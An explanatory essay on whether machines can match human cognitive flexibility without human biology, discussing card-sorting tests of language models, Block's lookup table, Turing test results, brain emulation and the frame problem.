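# Can a machine match human cognitive flexibility without a human brain or body?

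## What it would mean to match human flexibility without human biology

Cognitive flexibility is the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks and unexpected rule changes by learning or by recombining what one already knows. A cook uses it to finish a dish on a camping stove after the oven breaks halfway through making dinner. In people, this ability depends on a brain of living cells, housed in a body that has spent years sensing, moving and getting hungry. Artificial intelligence researchers have wanted to produce something like it in machines since the 1950s, and they still disagree with philosophers, psychologists and one another about how closely a machine would have to resemble a human. Some think anything able to behave like a human in every sort of situation would have to share the main structures behind human behaviour. Others think a very different kind of machine could match human flexibility.

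People disagree partly because "flexible", "human-like" and "embodied" each have several senses, and a claim can be plausible in one sense but false in another. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) complain in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* that general claims of flexibility are "only pointers" until somebody specifies the body and the tasks.

### Switching rules

Psychologists have not agreed on a definition of cognitive flexibility. *Measuring cognitive flexibility* (Hohl and Dolcos, 2024) identifies four conceptions in the literature, which treat it as an ability, a property of cognitive states, a personality trait or a component of creativity. Researchers most often treat it as an ability, and more narrowly as the ability to shift attention from one rule or task to another.

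Psychologists' best-known test of cognitive flexibility is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, from the 1940s. The version in *Assessing the role of attentional inhibition and cognitive flexibility* shows four cards on a screen, with one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow squares and four blue circles. The participant gets further cards one at a time and matches each to one of the four. A card with two red circles could go with the triangle (by colour), the stars (by number) or the blue circles (by shape). The participant isn't told the rule, only whether each choice was correct. After ten correct choices in a row, the rule changes without warning. The participant has to work out from a few errors that the old rule, say colour, no longer applies, and find the new one. Psychologists pay special attention to perseverative errors, in which someone keeps sorting by the old rule.

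Card sorting is an imprecise measure of flexibility. When the same people take the test twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.3 to 0.7, depending on which score is used, according to *Hot and Cool Executive Functions in Middle Childhood*. The test also requires memory and attention, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean inflexibility. In *A Novel Approach to Measuring an Old Construct*, Beckmann, Birney and Sternberg (2024) warn against defining flexibility as whatever card sorting measures.

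The machines that now take such tests are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives the primary training objective as next-token prediction, in which the network predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text and training adjusts the connections to reduce its errors. Developers usually then train the network further to follow instructions and solve problems, for instance by rewarding correct solutions. The model takes in text, and often images, and produces a continuation, but by itself it retains nothing from one call to the next. The software that turns it into an agent is called a harness. It gives the model observations and descriptions of the available tools, carries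 out the actions the model writes down, such as a search or a command, adds the results to the next input, and controls how much of the history the model receives.

The gap between these models and people on the card test has largely closed. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, gave a 64-card version to 30 people and to three models from 2024. On a scale from 0 to 1 for the number of rules completed, the people averaged 0.95. The models scored between 0.92 and 1.00 when they read the cards as text and reasoned step by step, and 0.10 or less when they had to answer at once. To rule out that the models were reciting a famous test, the researchers disguised it as a classification of alien planetary systems by orbit, atmosphere and number of moons, and the results showed the same pattern.

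*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports the opposite, with every model scoring well below people and getting no better at a rule the longer it stayed in force. Those models had to reply with the number of a card, which may have prevented the written reasoning that the good scores depended on. Later models have done better. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave ten models three tests. More of the models reached the human range on card sorting than on the other two tests, though that range came from only 11 people. The test software had to supply the record of earlier moves, which a person normally has to remember. This helps somewhat, but the record never contains the rule, so the model still has to infer it.

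In real work, a change of rule is seldom so clear. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents three interchangeable groups of tools for scheduling tasks. Only one group worked reliably, and which one changed without notice. The score multiplies the shares of calls that went to the reliable group after each change, so an agent that sends it half its calls after each of two changes gets 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14, though it still finished most of the tasks because it kept calling the unreliable tools alongside the reliable one. When Ye added an instruction to reuse whatever had last worked and switch after a failure, GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86, while two weaker models hardly improved. GPT-5.5's low initial score therefore reflected its default behavior more than its ability.

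### Learning new skills

"Flexibility" can mean switching between rules, as in sorting cards by shape instead of colour. Its other main use, for adapting to new situations such as having to finish dinner on a camping stove, is closer to what people usually mean by intelligence. Beckmann and colleagues trace this use back to the psychologist William Stern, who described intelligence as "general mental adaptability to new problems and conditions of life". They also point out that a situation can look new although old skills would work, or look familiar although they will fail, as when a driver gets into a hire car that has the wiper control where the indicators should be. The alien planets in Hao's study were new in the first way only. They show that the models were not reciting a text, but the task still had the structure of a well-known test.

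François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, built a definition on this second use. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, allowing for its initial knowledge, its amount of experience and how far the tasks depart from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. The tasks must also be new to the system's developers, who could otherwise do the adapting themselves and build in the answer.

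Chollet's formal definition of intelligence separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it generates, a distinction that people rarely make in everyday talk. The system takes in situations and feedback and generates the program, which is then frozen and evaluated. Chollet quantifies prior knowledge, experience and difficulty using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of symbols. On this account, a chess engine such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a skill program, and the intelligence was in the engineers who produced it.

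High skill at a fixed task is poor evidence of flexibility in a machine. It is fair to infer intelligence from skill in people, because those who play chess well had to learn it with general abilities. A machine can reach the same skill by what Chollet calls "radical shortcuts that run orthogonal to human cognition". The extreme case is a table that stores good responses for a dense sample of situations and handles a new situation by looking up its nearest neighbour. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game without getting any better at learning. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. Once the public could play against it, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days.

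Chollet's definition has its own weakness, because somebody has to choose the unfamiliar tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a test such as his ARC-AGI puzzles may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. It is also hard to say how much experience a language model brings to a task. A model may learn a new game from three examples, but only after reading more text than any person could.

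### Behaviour, organisation and material

A machine that acquired new skills as readily as people do might still make different mistakes. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-level" performance, which equals people's results, from "human-like" performance, which also reproduces their errors, hesitations and disagreements. Matching human flexibility requires human-level performance across the range of unfamiliar tasks that people can handle, but it doesn't require reproducing human failings such as forgetfulness.

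A machine could copy people in its behaviour, its functional organisation (which parts it has and how they affect one another) or its substrate (the physical material it runs on). The neuroscientist David Marr made a similar distinction in 1982, and cognitive scientists still use it. Marr's computational level covers the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses to solve the problem, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

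Marr's own example, as Ku and colleagues retell it, was a cash register, which can be compared with a shopkeeper using an abacus. Both add up prices, and for both the order of the items doesn't affect the total, so they match at the computational level. They use different algorithms, because the register converts each price into binary digits and adds those, while the shopkeeper represents decimal digits as bead positions and carries by hand. They also differ physically, since the register runs on transistors and the shopkeeper uses wood and fingers. If the shopkeeper switches to a picture of an abacus on a phone, the material changes but the algorithm doesn't.

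Two systems can be alike at one level without being alike at the others. Ying and colleagues note that a machine could reach human-like judgements through representations that are nothing like ours. Similarly, Momennejad (2022) argues in *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI* that research that succeeds at imitating behaviour, modelling the brain or engineering will not necessarily succeed at the other two. Multiple realisability is the thesis that one mental ability can run on different materials, which is a weaker claim than saying that any material would do.

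Whether the material matters depends on what the machine is meant to reproduce. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a simulated hurricane, which doesn't make anything wet, with a simulated calculator, which does add. Solving an unfamiliar problem looks more like adding, since a correct solution is correct whatever produced it. Carrying a sofa up an unfamiliar staircase is closer to the hurricane, because simulating it doesn't move a sofa. Whether a flexible machine would be conscious is a separate question, since consciousness and intelligence are, as the paper puts it, in principle orthogonal.

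### What counts as a body

The sofa example involves the body, which Marr's scheme puts at the implementation level with everything else physical. Chandaria and colleagues split that level into the causal structure inside a system, the functions of a living organism, and the coupling between an organism and its surroundings. They devised the split for theories of consciousness, but it also helps here because people who say intelligence needs embodiment mean quite different things by "embodiment".

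Some people use "body" to mean a physical one, such as a warehouse robot's, with parts that take up space and push against things. Others mean a loop of sensing and acting, in which the system's actions change what it senses next. This loop can be simulated. A program that steers a video game character has one, and so, to a lesser degree, does a language model that receives the error messages from its own commands. A security camera bolted to a wall is a physical object with a sensor, but it has no such loop.

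Grounding is a connection between symbols and the things they stand for. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a system's words could connect to anything other than more words. A program that ties the word "rain" to readings from a weather station has at least a little grounding, without having anything one would call a body.

A body in the most demanding sense is a living one, which must keep itself alive by finding food and holding its temperature steady, so things can go well or badly for it. The warehouse robot doesn't have this kind of body, because if its battery runs flat, someone plugs it in and it carries on where it stopped.

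Evidence for one of these requirements often does not support the next. For example, an experiment in which agents learned more by acting than by watching would support the need for a loop, but not the need for metabolism.

### How strong is the no-shortcuts presupposition?

The no-shortcuts presupposition is the assumption that anything capable of the full range of human behaviour must share the main structures that produce it in humans. A shortcut would produce the same range of behaviour with a much simpler or quite different structure. How much the presupposition excludes depends on what counts as a main structure.

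The weakest requirement for matching human flexibility rules out only tricks, such as lookup tables and canned replies. Someone can accept this requirement and still expect a flexible machine to work very differently inside from a human, as long as it really works things out.

A stronger version requires human-like functional organisation. The machine would need parts that perform the functions of human memory, attention, planning and perhaps emotion, connected in roughly the human way, though they could be made of silicon. If this version is right, researchers who examine how a flexible machine works should find that its functional organisation resembles ours.

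The most demanding view is that matching human flexibility requires a human-like body or human-like biology. On this view, a silicon copy of the brain's organisation would still fall short, because flexibility depends on living tissue or on having to keep oneself alive.

A machine with no living body that coped with unfamiliar tasks as well as people do would refute the biological version. The organisational version could not be refuted until someone had looked inside the machine, and even that might not refute the ban on tricks. It is easy to confuse these claims, for example by taking the failure of lookup tables as evidence that minds need metabolisms. Dietrich and colleagues say that we do not know how human-like a system has to be to have general intelligence, and that people often conflate human intelligence with human psychology as a whole.

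Any of the three can also be a claim about what is impossible or about what is impractical. A printed book could in principle replace the cash register by listing the total for every sequence of ten prices under £100. There are 10,000 such prices, counting in pence, so the book would need 10,000¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰, rows, which is far too many to print. Landgrebe and Smith make the bolder claim of impossibility in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, where they argue that machines mathematically cannot emulate the human mind. Chollet's 2019 objection to the neural networks of the day was practical. He argued that they needed a dense sample of the situations they would encounter, and that even 30 million examples had not been enough for driving. A single working machine would refute a claim of impossibility, while a claim of impracticality can be right when somebody makes it and wrong a few years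 later, as data, computing power and methods change.

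## The argument that human-like behaviour has no shortcuts

In 1637 René Descartes argued that it was practically impossible for a machine to stand in for a person across the whole of life. In part V of the *Discourse on the Method* he imagined machines that looked and moved exactly like people, and he gave two ways to tell the difference. The first was conversation. A machine might ask what you want when touched in one place and cry out in pain when touched in another, but it would never arrange its words to answer whatever anybody said. The second was the range of things it could do. It might do some things better than any person, as a clock keeps better time, but it would fail at others.

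Descartes attributed the breakdown to a machine's need for a separate arrangement of parts for each action, whereas he considered reason a universal instrument that serves in every kind of situation. He thought it "morally impossible", which then meant impossible for all practical purposes, to fit enough arrangements into one machine for it to handle all the situations that arise in life.

Jane O'Grady (2022), in *What exactly do we mean by the mind?*, notes how similar this is to the test the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In it, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing expected machines to do well. Unlike Descartes, he knew about computers that can run any program and so don't need new wheels and springs for each new job. But such a computer still needs a program, and that program could be exactly the series of separate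 arrangements Descartes had in mind.

### A table of every conversation

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that converses only by looking up stored conversations. A large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one participant always replies sensibly. The list is finite because only a limited number of strings of letters can be typed in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the team might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B, C, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

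This machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block also extends the idea from typing to behaviour in general. An intelligent being could have eyes that work like a film camera and pass on pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures is finite, and so is the number of sequences of them in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to each sequence. A robot with that list would act as sensibly as a person in every situation it could meet.

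If Block is right, human-like behaviour has a shortcut in principle, so the no-shortcuts presupposition fails as a claim about what is possible. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes his description, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. For instance, a list made last year might seem useless for talking about this morning's news. Block replies that the programmers could imitate an intelligent castaway who has heard no news for 25 years. This seems fair for conversation, but it is less convincing for flexibility, which is about coping with what has just changed. There Block has to fall back on the bigger list, which covers every possible input.

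Both the bigger list and the smaller one are too large to store. A conversation of 20 turns with 20 words each has 400 words. If there are ten sensible options for each word, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations. Block describes a smaller version that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so that only the judge's ten turns branch. That leaves 10²⁰⁰ conversations, but the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store 10¹²⁰ of them. Doubling the length of the conversation squares the total.

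The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought these numbers answered the objection to Turing based on Block's machine. *Can Machines Think?* (1985) treats the Turing test as a quick probe, a small sample of behaviour that is good evidence of much more. Dennett compared it to a test that counts a city as great if, on a randomly chosen day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. A city that offers all this almost certainly has good bookshops and hospitals too, although the test doesn't check for them. A small town could hire an orchestra and borrow a Rembrandt just to pass, but it would have little reason to.

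Dennett insisted that the judge must be free to ask about anything and must want to expose the machine. In the 1970s, a program called PARRY imitated a paranoid patient well enough to mislead psychiatrists, but this didn't impress Dennett because they had talked to it as they would to a patient. He argued that under unrestricted questioning, only a system with real flexibility and a great deal of knowledge about the world could keep up the imitation.

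The argument also has an evolutionary version. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, note that a creature run by Block's lookup table could never evolve. Having a long-term memory is the obvious way for creatures to behave, over generations, as if they had one.

### What is left when the table is gone

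This shows that a working machine must produce its replies from something far more compact than a list, but not that that something has to resemble a human mind. The printed book of every possible shopping total was impossible too, but that doesn't mean totals have to be computed with an abacus rather than a cash register.

Block's argument rules out one kind of inner process, the lookup table, as a basis for intelligence, but leaves open any number of others. He imagines that humans meet Martians, trade with them, enjoy their films, and then discover that Martian psychology works on different principles. One species might draw inferences directly from English sentences, for example, while the other first translates them into a logical notation, which takes more work at the start but makes the inferences simpler. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call the Martians unintelligent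 because of such differences. He admits that he can't say much about what intelligent processes must have in common beyond a certain "richness", which may have to do with abstract principles for learning and solving problems.

Block's table and Dennett's reply together support only the weakest version of the presupposition, which rules out tricks. The stronger version, that a flexible machine must be organised like a person, needs the further premise that human organisation is the only compact arrangement that works, or the only one anybody could find. Hubert Dreyfus looked for that premise in the living body, and Robert French in small facts about how people associate ideas.

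### Flugblogs and seagulls

French, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that a clever judge could expose any machine that had not lived a human life by asking questions whose answers people are never taught. The judge might ask how well "Flugblogs" would work as a name for a breakfast cereal, whether "Flugly" would suit a child's teddy bear or a glamorous film star, or how to rate pens as weapons and banana splits as medicine. People can answer immediately, and their answers are similar, because they draw on thousands of associations formed by eating, growing up and watching the same sort of films. The judge could poll a sample of people beforehand and see which of the test's two respondents strayed from the average answers.

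Reaction times could also distinguish a machine from a person. People recognise "butter" as a word slightly faster just after seeing "bread". A machine would have to reproduce that pattern over a huge number of word pairs, and French thought it could do so only if it had experienced the world as people do.

French argued that the Turing test detects human intelligence rather than intelligence in general, but he did not conclude that machines can't be intelligent. He compared the test to one for flight, devised by philosophers on an island where the only flying things anyone has seen are seagulls. Something passes if nobody can distinguish it from a seagull on a radar screen, so aeroplanes, bats and hummingbirds all fail. His argument therefore supports the no-shortcuts view less than it first appears to. If he is right, a machine without a human life will fail questions like the one about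 Flugly, but it may still be able to finish dinner on the camping stove, or do anything else that flexibility calls for. His questions test for human-like performance in Ying and colleagues' sense, which goes beyond human-level performance.

Peter Turney, a computer scientist, challenged the premise about experience early, in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001). His program sent queries to a search engine covering about 350 million web pages and scored pairs of ideas by how much more often their words appeared together than chance would predict. It gave sensible answers to a sample of French's questions. The program had no body, but it could draw on associations that French thought only experience could supply, because they were reflected in what people with that experience had written. French himself allowed in *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012) that enormous stores of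 recorded human life might give machines a renewed chance of passing the test.

### What happened when machines took the test

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly telling the person from the machine after five minutes. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran his original three-party test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted with another participant and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. The 284 participants were either students or people recruited online.

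Judges picked GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, as the human over a real person in 73 per cent of its games. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Both models had instructions to play a rather shy young person who knows internet slang. When they had no character to play, judges picked GPT-4.5 in 36 per cent of its games and LLaMa in 38 per cent.

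Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. Block had used it in 1981 to show how easily people can be fooled. ELIZA looks for keywords, ranking "father" above "everybody", and gives a stock reply, such as a question about your father. It also repeats your sentences back to you with "me" changed to "you". Judges picked it as the human over a real person in 23 per cent of its games, slightly more often than they picked GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, which was given no character to play.

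The Turing test result matters because machines beat people at a test that many philosophers had used as a byword for the difficulty of building a thinking machine, but it is weak evidence of flexibility. An instruction to adopt a personality doubled GPT-4.5's score, but it can't have doubled the model's ability to cope with the unexpected. The test was also a quick probe, in Dennett's terms, but hardly an unrestricted one. Most of the judges made small talk, much as psychiatrists had talked to PARRY as they would to a patient, and few tried anything like French's rating questions. Five minutes also left little time for a plan to go wrong.

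In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a much harder version of the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges interview each candidate for two hours. A machine that can keep up small talk for five minutes may or may not be able to keep its life story consistent for that long, but a judge at least has time to teach it something new and see how it uses what it learned.

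### Is human text a shortcut?

The models that passed had no table of conversations. The larger LLaMa model has 405 billion adjustable numbers, or about 4 × 10¹¹, while even the compact version of Block's machine would need 10²⁰⁰ entries for a short chat. Such a network memorises some passages but has to generate most of its replies. It therefore seems to satisfy the ban on tricks, at least the trick of looking up replies in a table.

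But a language model acquires its abilities in a way no person could. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) contrasts people, who learn to talk by interacting in a shared world, with a network that learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist, thinks it more accurate to say that such a model plays a set of possible characters than a single one, because each word is drawn partly at random and a different draw would have made a different speaker. A user can also return to an earlier point in a conversation and take another branch, which is impossible when talking to a person. The possible conversations form a tree rather like Block's, except that the model generates each branch on request. Shanahan calls the behaviour very human-like on the surface but the process underneath "radically exotic".

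If he is right, these models are already a partial shortcut, because they produce a large share of human verbal behaviour with an organisation quite unlike ours in some respects. Researchers have to look inside the models to find out whether they resemble us in other respects. Shanahan's earlier work doesn't make human structure a condition of intelligence either. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), he defines intelligence by success in a wide variety of environments, including ones the system has never seen, and suggests that several features of consciousness that occur together in people might occur separately in a machine. In *Minds Like Ours*, he calls basing an AI on the brain's architecture the most obvious way to make it human-like as well as human-level. But he adds that this approach has its own difficulties, and he treats engineering from first principles as another route to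 the human level. His 2016 essay "Conscious exotica" addresses a different question from how a machine might become flexible. In *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*, he describes the essay as an attack on the idea that a being could be so strange that nobody could ever know whether it was conscious.

When a machine has learned from human text, its behaviour is also weaker evidence of what produces it. Schwitzgebel and Pober explain this by comparison with mimicry in biology. A rattlesnake's rattle goes with venom, but a harmless gopher snake can make a similar sound by shaking its tail in dry brush. It does so because of how other animals react to rattlesnakes, so its sound is not evidence of venom. Similarly, when a person writes that the capital of California is Sacramento, you can normally infer that the person knows it. A network that has just been trained on human text writes the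 sentence because people have written sentences like it. It would write something else if people had, even if the capital were still Sacramento.

Their conclusion concerns consciousness, but the same reasoning applies to memory, planning or any other inner structure one might infer from conversation. Dennett's city test works because no sensible town would go to such lengths just to pass it. Developers, however, can spend several hundred million dollars training a language model to produce the human-like conversation being tested. The model may have developed the inner structures during training, but one would have to examine it directly to find out.

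Schwitzgebel and Pober acknowledge limits to the argument. A mimic can actually have the trait it imitates, especially if having it is the easiest way to keep up the resemblance, and a demanding enough audience might force a mimic to develop a long-term memory. Developers also reward models for getting facts right and completing tasks, and to that extent the models are not pure mimics. Mimicry also explains a warm greeting much better than a correct solution to a new problem, because resembling human writing does not make a solution correct. Tests with checkable answers are therefore better evidence of flexibility than any amount of convincing conversation.

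### Could the brain be impossible to copy?

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith combine the no-shortcuts view with a claim about mathematics. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2023) sets out their argument. It starts from the premise that the human brain is a complex system. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do. They say nobody can build such a model for a complex system. They conclude that human-level artificial intelligence is impossible and put it in the same class as a perpetual motion machine.

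Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" to mean more than "complicated". A complex system's behaviour depends on its long history, not only on its last state or two. Averaging over time and space loses information about the system. Tiny initial differences grow into large ones, as in turbulent water, and the set of states the system can be in may change. Landgrebe and Smith find these properties throughout the living brain, including in the turbulence in its blood vessels.

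Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, accepts for the sake of argument that the brain is like this, but disputes the rest of Landgrebe and Smith's case. He objects that they claim no mathematics could ever model such systems, but show only that existing mathematics doesn't. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. They rely on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for their claim that no revolution in mathematics will help.

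Rapaport also rejects the premise that human-like behaviour has no shortcuts. He distinguishes simulating a system, which only requires the same outputs for the same inputs, from emulating it, which requires the same internal steps. Landgrebe and Smith demand emulation, and he sees no reason why artificial intelligence should need it. People vary, and a machine's behaviour only has to fall within the human range. People themselves also lack a complete model of the world they cope with. They ignore nearly everything, and couldn't act if they didn't. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

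Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ask for perfection. They say nobody can model, at any level of exactness, how even a foraging parrot masters a situation it has never met, let alone how a person does. This is a better position than the one Rapaport attacks, but it still assumes that builders need a predictive model of a person or animal before they can make a machine with the same abilities.

A model can behave realistically without predicting exactly what the real system will do. Suppose that an error in a weather model doubles every two days. After 20 days it has grown about a thousandfold (2¹⁰ = 1,024) and the forecast is useless, but the model still produces realistic fronts, showers and dry spells. Similarly, growing errors would ruin a machine's prediction of what one particular person will say next Tuesday, but they wouldn't prevent the machine from saying something sensible that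 day.

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, which examines the same book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon makes a related point about coping. If coping with a complex world means doing as well as someone with an accurate model of it, then people don't cope either. A computer might meet a lower standard without the model. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the argument Simon criticises has this flaw, but say they never made that argument.

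ChatGPT has weakened one part of Landgrebe and Smith's case. They claim in their book that it is impossible even to begin collecting the data for a neural network whose replies would suit any given conversation as a whole. Rapaport observed in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did produce such replies, though he denied that it understood them. The ability emerged as training improved the network's predictions, without anyone at OpenAI first writing down a mathematical theory of conversation. Landgrebe and Smith class all language models as narrow systems that can answer only within the range of their training text. Researchers can test this claim about flexibility by giving the models tasks from outside that range. Iris van Rooij and colleagues have since offered a different argument for impossibility, a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable.

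### Copying the brain anyway

Brain emulation follows the no-shortcuts view literally by copying the brain's biological structure neuron by neuron. A successful human emulation would fully meet the requirement for human-like organisation. It would also refute the claim that flexibility needs living tissue, although it might well need a simulated body to be of any use.

The most complete attempts to model a brain concern the fruit fly's, which has about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a working model of it for *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), using a map of the connections that other researchers had traced through thousands of electron microscope images. Every neuron in the model follows the same rule. Its voltage drifts back towards a resting level, incoming signals push it up or down, and the neuron fires when the voltage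 crosses a threshold. The strength of each connection depends on the number of contacts between the two cells, and the chemical that the first cell probably releases determines whether its signals raise or lower the second cell's voltage. When Shiu's team switched on the model's sugar-tasting neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The team also used the model to identify neurons involved in cleaning the antennae, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of its predictions.

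That result is notable for so crude a model, and it counts a little against the idea that an emulation must track every molecule before it does anything lifelike. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected the model to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed and fed. A video of the walking might exaggerate the brain model's role, since a few of its output neurons set commands such as speed and direction, and separate software worked out how to move the legs.

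Mammals are much further off. In *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation* (2025), a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle ran about nine million detailed model neurons with 26 billion connections on Fugaku, one of the world's largest supercomputers. The team filled in the wiring from general data about cell types and pathways, so the simulation reproduces the statistics of a mouse's cortex rather than the brain of a particular mouse. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and nobody has a map of its connections.

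The inability to learn may be a bigger obstacle than size. The connection strengths in Shiu's model are fixed, so nothing that happens to the simulated fly changes how it responds later. A living fly can learn to avoid a smell after about a minute of smelling it while receiving electric shocks.

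## The argument that flexible thought needs a living body

An electric shock is bad for a living fly, but nothing that happens to Shiu's model is good or bad for it. Some philosophers, neuroscientists and biologists think this difference helps explain why machines have coped so badly with unexpected situations. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain as one of four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. Mitchell finds this assumption in Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's early hypothesis that a system for manipulating symbols, much like a digital computer, has everything general intelligence needs. She also finds it in modern neural networks, which she compared to a brain in a vat because they took in data without acting on the world.

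There are at least four arguments that flexible thought needs a body. They concern relevance, meaning, interaction and staying alive, and the kind of body needed depends on the argument.

### Knowing what matters

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, a difficulty for programs that use logic to reason about actions. When a robot moves a cup from a table to a shelf, its program has to record that the cup is now on the shelf and that the table is still standing, the walls are still white and the door is still shut. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need close to 100,000 rules to state what each action leaves unchanged. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), Shanahan later used mathematical logic to describe the unchanging facts efficiently, while Dennett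 and the philosopher Jerry Fodor saw a deeper problem in explaining how anyone picks out the few facts relevant to a situation without going through all the others.

Dennett imagined a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about the wagon's wheels, when the bomb goes off. The designers tell a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, so it sits outside the room, identifying thousands of them and ignoring each one.

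The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI from 1965 onwards, argued that explicit rules could never solve this problem. Whether a fact is relevant depends on the situation, so a rule for recognising relevant facts would need a second rule for when to apply it, the second would need a third, and so on. He thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies with skills and needs, so they see a chair as something to sit on from the start, rather than working out its use from neutral facts.

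A question about a car wash shows the difficulty. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a user of the social network Mastodon, who told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four said he should walk. A programmer might try to handle such questions with the rule that one should walk any distance under 500 metres. The rule would need an exception for errands that involve the car, and that exception would need its own exceptions for somebody who only wants to check the queue or whose car is already there. A person with a dirty car doesn't need any of these rules, because they know the trip is for washing the car.

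Language models contain no written rules about errands, so the regress doesn't arise for them in this form. They still get such questions wrong in a way Dreyfus might have expected. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), six of seven models preferred walking over driving to a car wash 100 metres away in all six phrasings of the question. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving. Driving is the right answer because the goal is to wash the car, but changing the goal had smaller effects in no consistent direction.

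The same weakness appears well beyond car washes. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,145 questions that hide an impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among numbers and practical details. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to go along with it 54.8 per cent of the time. The researchers had selected questions that fooled a model, so this doesn't show how often such failures happen in everyday use. They also went back to cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but carried on regardless. When asked about the fact without the surrounding task, each model got more than 90 per cent of these cases right.

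Dreyfus could call this another case of the frame problem, since the models have the knowledge but don't apply it when it matters. That seems fair, but none of these models has a body, so the lack of one can't explain why some succeed and others fail, or why the same model does well with one prompt and badly with another. The seventh model in *The Model Says Walk*, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six phrasings. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 when its prompt consisted of STAR, a job-interview technique of setting out the situation, task, action and result. When the same technique was part of a longer prompt, it was right between 0 and 30 per cent of the time.

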